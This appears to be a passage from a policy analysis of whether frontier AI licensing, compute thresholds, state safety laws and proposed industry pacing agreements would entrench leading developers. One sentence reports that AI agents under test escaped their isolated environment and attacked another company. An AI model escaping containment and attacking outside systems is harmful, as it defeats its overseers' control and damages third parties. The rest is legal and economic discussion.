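A licensing regime would work more like drug approval than like any of these rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, traces the American system to 1938, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to demand evidence that a new drug was safe before it went on sale. A medicine containing a toxic solvent had recently killed more than 100 people. At first the agency had 60 days to reject a drug. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required trials to test whether a drug worked.

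These rules appear to have hurt small drug companies. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Thomas that found large negative effects. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, found that the first high-risk medical device of a new type spent longer in the approval process than the devices that followed it. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for firms that moved early.

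Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but that they fell once the FDA had published clear guidelines for a type of device. The first applicant evidently waits longer while the regulator learns, and later applicants benefit, which may help challengers compete with the leader. But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first in a new device market, perhaps because they could less easily afford the delay. Approval times also leave out firms that never applied, so they are an incomplete measure of how many competitors the process keeps out.

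Experience with the regulator could give established developers a further advantage. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers should need authorisation before training any model above a large compute threshold. The regulator and the developer would write the safety requirements together during training, and the developer would then run experiments to show that the model met each one. A company doing this for the second time could reuse its tests and trained staff, while a newcomer would have neither. Published guidelines would narrow the gap, as they seem to have done for devices. The plan borrows mainly from aircraft certification, which has an excellent safety record, but that record does not show whether new manufacturers can enter the market.

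### Evidence that regulation is not the main cause

Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that rising federal regulation could not explain why Americans have been starting fewer businesses. If regulation generally kept new firms out, its growth might explain the decline. Their paper, *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018), compared industries using census data on new firms and job turnover, along with RegData, a database that measures regulation by counting restrictive words in the federal code.

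Counting words is a crude way to measure regulation, though. Trebbi and colleagues checked RegData against four major changes in American law. RegData showed the new burden on hospitals after the 2010 health reform, but missed the effects of a 2009 credit card law and tighter drug-manufacturing rules in 2008. After a 2005 law exempted oil and gas producers from environmental rules, it showed more regulation instead of less. Errors like these tend to make a real effect look smaller, so Goldschlag and Tabarrok's finding is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears.

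An average across industries can also hide the effect of particular rules. Trebbi and colleagues cite a study by List and others that found air-quality rules greatly reduced the number of new plants in New York State during the 1980s. The two results are compatible, because some rules may sharply reduce entry in the industries they cover while the long national decline in new businesses has other causes.

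### What carries over to frontier AI

The app study is a poor guide to the size of any effect among frontier developers, whose training runs cost far more than compliance. It is more relevant to small firms that adapt existing models cheaply. If a law covered these firms, many might never start, including some that would have succeeded.

With so few frontier developers, losing one would matter far more than losing thousands of unpopular apps. In a market of five equal developers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration is 2,000. If one left and the others divided its customers equally, the index would rise to 2,500, the level above which US competition authorities called a market highly concentrated in their 2010 guidelines. Yet economists could hardly prove that a rule caused the departure, since a failed model or a lost investor might just as easily have caused it.

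Exempting small firms should protect most start-ups, but the American and French evidence suggests that it would shift the pressure to developers just above the cutoff. Some might stay below it to avoid the rules. A French firm could do this by employing slightly fewer people, but a developer avoiding a compute threshold might have to accept a weaker model, so the temptation would be strongest for developers that do not need to match the frontier. An exemption based on revenue also would not help a small company that wanted to build a frontier model if the licence requirement depended on compute.

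An exemption also would not control how customers react. A bank or hospital worried about its own liability may choose a large, certified AI supplier over a small, exempt one, much as websites kept Google when the GDPR took effect. The websites' reaction largely faded within seven months in a market where regulators imposed no fines. A similar reaction to an AI law might last longer if regulators enforced it.

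## What AI companies have lobbied for and against

If Stigler was right about why industries accept regulation, the leading AI developers should be asking governments to require permits. The bills they have supported and opposed are a better test of this than their speeches, because a company can praise regulation in general and still fight every bill that would apply to it.

### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

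On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that licenses AI work above a certain scale of capability and can revoke those licences. He added that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects.

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft. The draft placed its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. In a paper it gave officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although it could be used in high-risk ways. The month he testified to the Senate, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he took this back within days.

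One can reconcile the two positions, since the licence was meant for powerful future models and the European draft covered products already on sale. But OpenAI risked little by supporting the licence, because no bill for one was close to passing. Altman later dropped the idea. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

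### Two California bills

In California, developers had to take positions on bills that set more specific duties. SB 1047 would have required developers training the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

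| Firm | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Did not endorse; asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | No public endorsement; trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed, largely because of the risk to open-weight models | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step after the signing |
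| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Opposed | Critical; wanted Congress to set the rules |

The richest companies fought SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents seek regulation to keep others out. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was then a newcomer. But SB 1047 would not have required a licence, so the companies' positions on it do not show how they would have responded to a bill that did.

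The amendments Anthropic requested in July 2024 are better evidence of its aims than its final position. It asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to rely mainly on liability after a disaster, instead of penalties for poor precautions beforehand. Both requests make it unlikely that Anthropic wanted a permit board. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, which began planning for a public computing cluster that could help its potential competitors.

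Opponents of SB 1047 had commercial interests too. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator warned that the bill would hurt small companies, including those building on open-weight models. Both firms invest in such companies. Newsom vetoed the bill for nearly the opposite reason, saying it covered only the largest models and might miss dangerous smaller ones.

### Money for elections

Companies and investors have also begun spending on elections. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It backs candidates who favour light, national rules over state laws. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

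These sums suggest that much of the industry's political money has gone towards weaker rules. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, draws a different conclusion from lobbying in general. Reported spending on US federal lobbying reached $5.3 billion in 2025, about one and a half times the combined cost of four of the main market regulators, and the column concludes that companies cannot be spending so much to get fewer rules. But the total doesn't show what they asked for, and a company may spend heavily every year just to stop a bill from passing.

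### What policy experts said about industry influence

Most lobbying happens in private, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work close to it. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff, grantmakers and several Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They defined capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a law that companies had weakened would count, and so would one that shut out competitors.

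| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The social or technical standing of company leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees feared that the industry would obtain weak rules or none. They described companies trying to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and to widen its exemption for open-source models. Two independently mentioned a new entrant, the French start-up Mistral. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior official, had lobbied for a provision that would exempt the company.

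Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to limit competition. One expert thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said that developers weren't trying to build such barriers because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that its competitors have to pay to match them.

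Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had already been captured, but the study can't settle that question. The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability, not at random, and showed them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. The counts therefore show which channels these experts recognised as important, not how often companies used each one or whether it changed a law. The interviews also took place before the main fight over SB 1047, and before the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

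Wei and colleagues add that companies sometimes accuse others of capture when the accusation serves their own interests.

### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

The best-known accusation came in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to Jack Clark, who had written that AI systems are more like something grown than made. In a May 2025 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks had called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said that Anthropic had exaggerated them far beyond the evidence.

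In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their fears. He also reported that the commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but considered the company hypocritical for continuing to build the technology it feared.

In 2025 the accusation did not fit Anthropic's lobbying well, because the state law it had just endorsed required disclosure and kept nobody out of the market. The accusation became more plausible in June 2026, when Amodei wrote in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and that AI needed something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks,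 biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could then block a model's release, which would give it much the same power as a licensing authority.

To protect against abuse, Anthropic's proposal would let officials block a model only because of those four risks, and would require safeguards against political favouritism. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

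In August, Amodei responded on X to the accusation of regulatory capture. According to Kahn, he said Anthropic had tried hard to design proposals that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted developers with low revenue or low training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but attributed this to the amount of compute it needs. He thought open-weight models were only a partial answer because people still need compute to run them.

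This is a good answer for start-ups that never approach the frontier. It helps less for a company trying to get there, which would lose its exemption just as it became a serious competitor. Developers of open-weight models also cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a model can withdraw it if officials object. Approval before release would therefore matter more to Meta than to Anthropic. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, calls Meta the competitor most exposed to such a system. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, but the testing regime outlined in his essay has no separate provision for them.

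Kahn compared Anthropic's critics to people who would abolish food safety rules because large restaurant chains can comply more easily. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, while frontier AI has a handful of developers.

### An industry body to test models

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of authority, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund the new body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier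 model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said the self-regulating label was a "fig leaf" for a new government agency. He argued that drugs and aircraft take years to approve, and that AI models would also have to wait while China moved ahead.

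If investors expect a 10% annual return, delaying a $1 billion model by 30 days would cost its owner about $8 million in financing, compared with about $50 million for a six-month delay. Hassabis's timetable would therefore be a minor obstacle if the body kept to it, but a small staff and a long list of models could easily slow the body down.

Certification might also help the companies that receive it. Hassabis called frontier status "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", and cautious customers could prefer developers that have it.

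OpenAI had meanwhile begun asking for regulation again. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for a federal framework with severe-risk evaluations, transparency reports and outside audits. Much of the press asked why OpenAI had written it. A reviewer at the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined what would make it work and found that its main requirements depended on steps the blueprint did not specify. On 9 September the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills.

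Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* compares this with American meat inspection in 1906. The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, which had given them access to European markets, and objected mainly to paying for it. Congress let the Treasury pay, and smaller packers had to meet the same requirements. Hassabis, by contrast, proposes that AI developers fund the body that tests them. That would save taxpayers money but make the body financially dependent on the companies it judges.

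### Pacing the frontier, or forming a cartel

In September 2026, the argument shifted from who should approve models to how fast companies should build them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Altman later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", in an interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to verify a slowdown and for rules that would bind every company at once.

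Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same sort of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of competitors. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

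Sacks replied "go ahead" the next day. In the post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked, without suspending antitrust law to form a cartel or sending evaluators to police competitors that weren't even at the frontier. He also accused them of wanting official approval to replace product liability, a company's legal responsibility for harm its products cause. Townhall says replacing liability with approval might favour large firms because an audit costs roughly the same whatever a company sells, whereas liability grows with the harm.

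Critics of big business reached similar conclusions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but did not want the industry to police itself. Amodei had offered bank supervisors as a precedent, and in a newsletter on the same essay, Karpf pointed out that they have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

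METR's independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's money comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial ties to the developer, so the dispute is mostly over which ties should count.

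A column in Il Foglio applied Salop and Scheffman's theory to the plan, arguing that a limit Anthropic accepts voluntarily gives it an advantage only if the state imposes the same limit on others. The column said Anthropic was now both Yandle's preacher, who makes the moral case for a rule, and his bootlegger, who profits from it.

That may be true without making the proposal a bad one. The meatpackers wanted export markets, but federal inspectors could still have found diseased meat. Sacks himself argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had a selfish reason to be careful, because customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could lead to enormous lawsuits. And even if Amodei believes every word of his essay, the rules he wants could leave Anthropic with fewer competitors.

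The effect on competition depends largely on which companies have to slow down. A limit that applies only to the leaders weakens their position by giving everyone else time to catch up. If it also applies to companies approaching the frontier, the current ranking could become fixed, and the leaders could keep selling their existing models while spending less on new ones. Amodei favours regulating all US frontier companies, including unwilling ones. Much of the dispute with Sacks would therefore depend on how "frontier company" is defined, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* describes the group only in general terms.

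Chinese commentators accused the United States as a whole of regulatory capture. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, as saying the essay sought to hold back China's AI through "regulatory monopolies".

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Sacks was right that either company could lawfully slow down alone. Anthropic objects that this would only change who was in front. A joint slowdown could avoid that problem, but American law treats agreements between competitors very differently from independent decisions.

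Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

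A safety motive might not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, since most of the potential victims of a catastrophe are not their customers. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and years of litigation would be expensive even for one that won.

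The design of a pause affects its legal risk. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until it was safe to resume. If each company decided for itself under public pressure, there would be no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract would carry the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The features that would make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

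Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, suggests that competitors would be safer investing jointly in safety research while each set its own development schedule. That would protect the research but leave out the coordinated slowdown that Amodei wants. He acknowledged in a footnote that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers.

### Proposed safe harbours

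Lawyers had been working on this before Amodei's essay. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that Anthropic had already asked regulators to say which kinds of safety cooperation were allowed. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes several ways to protect it:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a pause would need a new exception, which Felstead would make narrow, temporary and open to review.
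- Congress could copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. This would cover warnings about dangerous models more naturally than a pause.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a joint inquiry into the subject.
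- Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view in advance, through what it calls a business review.

The last two would be quicker but offer less protection, because federal officials cannot stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. Felstead's simplest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. Developers would be obeying a law rather than conspiring, so the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. They would also lose control over when the pause began and ended, which partly answers the charge that they were acting as a cartel. But Congress would have to decide which developers to cover, and critics could raise the same objections they raise to a licence.

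On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce these promises, and a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty. Each company can keep them without limiting its output, so they raise little of the antitrust problem that a joint pause would. The Accord also does not keep newcomers out of the market.

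## Which AI developers the rules reach and what compliance costs

The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois impose enforceable duties on frontier developers, which the White House Accord does not. All four laws use training compute to determine which models they cover.

The state laws are similar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's bill originally also required a training cost above $100 million, but that the final version adopted California's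 definition of a covered model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, uses California's compute and revenue thresholds.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how much compute it used.

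| Law | Who bears the main duties | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
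| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California's, plus registration; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Article 101 of the Act sets the European fine. The state laws target what they call catastrophic risk, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute to the incident by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

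### Registration without approval

None of the four laws requires a licence. A Californian developer can publish its report on the day it releases a model, and no official has to approve the report or the model.

Illinois comes closest, because from January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. However, the Senate's version requires the statement to list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and gives no grounds on which the agency could refuse a complete one. A developer that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day plus the unpaid fees. New York opened a similar registration portal on 10 November 2026. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state can also act against companies that don't register, but that a spokeswoman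 would not explain how.

The Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That could hurt a developer badly, but it still doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

Developers' duties may grow. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's regulator adopt rules to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements. That wording fits additional paperwork more naturally than a permit requirement, which would probably need a new statute. A California State Assembly committee analysis described a version of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030. California dropped the audits before enacting the law, but Illinois later required them from 2028.

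### Which companies are covered

Illinois will publish a list of the large developers that register, so an official count should soon exist. The best figure for now is an indirect one from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in July 2025. The number that bear the heaviest state duties could be lower, because of the revenue test, or higher, because New York's law can also cover foreign developers. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to register in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

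Europe's lower line must catch more models. Caputo notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already qualifies.

According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its headquarters. The law exempts qualifying academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

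The rules appear not to cover start-ups that adapt other companies' models. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute. A start-up that spends $2 million adjusting an open-weight model has not used that much, even if the original developer did.

A company that crosses the compute threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue faces lighter rules. It must publish basic information about each model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to publish a safety framework. In both SB 53 and the Illinois Senate's version, the fines for breaking the disclosure rules apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that neglects its duties faces little risk of a penalty from the attorney general.

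Revenue is an odd measure of size in this industry. Because the test includes affiliates, a small laboratory inside a large company counts as large, while an independent laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing doesn't count as large. This favors well-funded entrants, but it also means that a company could train one of the world's most capable models and have to disclose less to the public than a competitor with high revenue.

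### What the duties might cost

No one has yet paid for an audit required by the Illinois law, and neither its Senate version nor SB 53 estimates the cost of compliance. Both texts show where the costs will arise.

Leading developers already do much of the required work. California's legislature found that the major ones had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. Under SB 53, developers can also use a system card, the technical document they commonly publish with a new model, as the required report if it contains the right information. The law therefore adds less to these companies' expenses than the full cost of the work. A newcomer has to build the whole programme, which gives established developers the advantage that a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. The revenue test postpones most of that expense until the newcomer has substantial sales.

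The cost of audits is harder to estimate. The Californian committee wanted to wait until 2030 because the AI auditing industry was still new. Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in frontier safety, bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and gives auditors access to unredacted documents. These conditions are sensible, but with few qualified auditors, they could make an audit expensive. Illinois will also divide the cost of administering its law among the registered developers, and the Senate's version does not say whether larger companies pay more. If administration cost $5 million a year and five companies shared it equally, each would owe $1 million a year.

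A deliberately high guess for a developer's compliance costs is $25 million a year, enough for 50 employees at $400,000 each plus $5 million in audits and fees.

| Compared with | Share taken by $25 million |
|---|---|
| Revenue of $500 million | 5% |
| A $1 billion training run | 2.5% |
| Anthropic's revenue, at the August 2026 rate of $65 billion a year | 0.04% |

A company just above the revenue threshold would notice a compliance cost of this size, and one just below might put off crossing it, as French firms put off hiring a 50th employee. The cost would not determine whether a company can compete at the frontier, because the training run costs 40 times as much. These laws also don't make companies wait for approval, so they avoid the financing cost of a licence.

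The state fines are small by the same standard. At Anthropic's August rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue and $3 million about 24 minutes. Europe's maximum fine rises with turnover and would be €600 million for a firm with a turnover of €20 billion.

Overlapping laws add some cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard and audits as the most significant difference between them. A developer covered by all three can prepare one framework and meet the shortest reporting deadline. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it included independent audits.

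### How a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 / 3^t

after t years. The next table also prices that compute at $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, the estimate Anderljung and colleagues made in 2023. Cheaper chips would make the later figures lower still.

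| Years later | Compute for the same capability | Cost of that compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | At the American line |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $33 million | Below the American line, above the European one |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million | Just above the European line |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | $3.7 million | Below both |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.2 million | Below both |

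A fixed compute threshold therefore stops covering developers who later reach the same capability with less compute. If the first model could help someone make a biological weapon, so could the equally capable model that costs $1.2 million four years later, but its developer would have no obligations under a 10^26 rule. This helps new entrants but is bad for safety if the capability is still dangerous by then.

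A fixed capability threshold, by contrast, would reach more developers over time. A law covering every model able to give expert help with a biological weapon would at first apply to a few rich companies. Four years later it would apply to anyone with $1.2 million to spend on compute, and a $10 million audit would cost about eight times as much as the training. A licence would be worse for such a developer, who would need permission to build a model that the leading companies had surpassed long before. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it also found that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed.

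Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, which shows how briefly a compute threshold can keep a capability regulated. At a threefold annual improvement in efficiency, the compute needed to match a model falls by about 30% in four months. An open-weight developer matching a 10^26 FLOP model after that delay would need only about 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the state laws would not cover it. Matching a model trained with ten times as much compute would still put the developer well above the threshold, and the compute needed would take just over two years to fall below it.

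Meanwhile, companies trying to reach the current frontier use more compute, which puts them over a fixed compute threshold. The number of covered models can therefore grow, even as developers who reproduce older capabilities need less compute and fall below the threshold. Companies that newly cross it may be far behind the leaders by then, so a threshold meant for the largest developers can end up regulating ordinary competitors.

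SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, so that they continue to cover only developers at the frontier. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the statute, and raising the threshold would exempt developers behind the frontier whose models might still be dangerous.

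### When training compute stops measuring capability

Threshold rules were developed when most of a model's compute went into pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took roughly 99% of the training budget. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that 10 to 20% of the budget was spent after pretraining, and they expected that share to rise.

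Models like o1 also do better when they have more computing power and time to work on a question. A regulator that counts only training compute misses this improvement, and may also miss a system of many small models working together, each below the threshold.

Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used when one model generates training data for another, failed runs that engineers restart, and learning that continues after a model's release. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, but it doesn't mention compute used to generate data. If states count differently, a model could be covered in one and exempt in another, and developers would have a reason to keep their totals just under the threshold.

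Pretraining at scale needs scarce chips and energy, so regulators could find the leading developers by following those resources. Caputo argued in January 2025 that if progress came from other methods, many more companies might build frontier models and regulators would struggle to keep track of them. Researchers already disagreed then about whether pretraining was reaching its limits, but six months later Ball and Ramakrishnan still counted only a few American firms at the frontier. Caputo's argument complicates the concentration claim, because the change that would most weaken compute thresholds would also let in more competitors.

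Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They recommend that lawmakers be ready to change both what a threshold measures and its numerical value.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace it with the developer's spending. Their sample threshold is $1 billion in general-purpose AI research and development, either spent in the past year or planned for the current one. They compare this approach with the regulation of banking and insurance, where products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, can focus on the product because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

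Some dangers depend more on the company than on any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's security systems, or a foreign government might steal an algorithm and use it to train a powerful model elsewhere. A rule that covers only models above a threshold would not address either problem.

They also argue against using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because companies would have a reason not to look for capabilities that would bring them under the law. A spending trigger avoids that incentive, and officials can check spending in a company's accounts without settling how to measure deception in an AI system.

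A threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would burden entrants less than a compute or capability threshold, because a $10 million audit could never exceed 1% of a covered company's annual research budget. It would also cover rich laboratories with no sales, which the state laws treat as small. But it would exempt a company that spent $50 million reproducing a dangerous model, as a compute threshold might. It would also need updating as research budgets grow, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need changing less often than a model-based threshold.

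The American states use compute to identify the regulated activity and revenue to choose which companies bear most of the burden.

### Concentration before the rules

In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed notable frontier models from five American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). The list gave examples and did not measure market share, but it describes a small field before any of the four laws' frontier duties applied. Europe's were due to start that summer, and California's followed in January 2026. President Trump had already revoked a 2023 executive order that used a 10^26 threshold.

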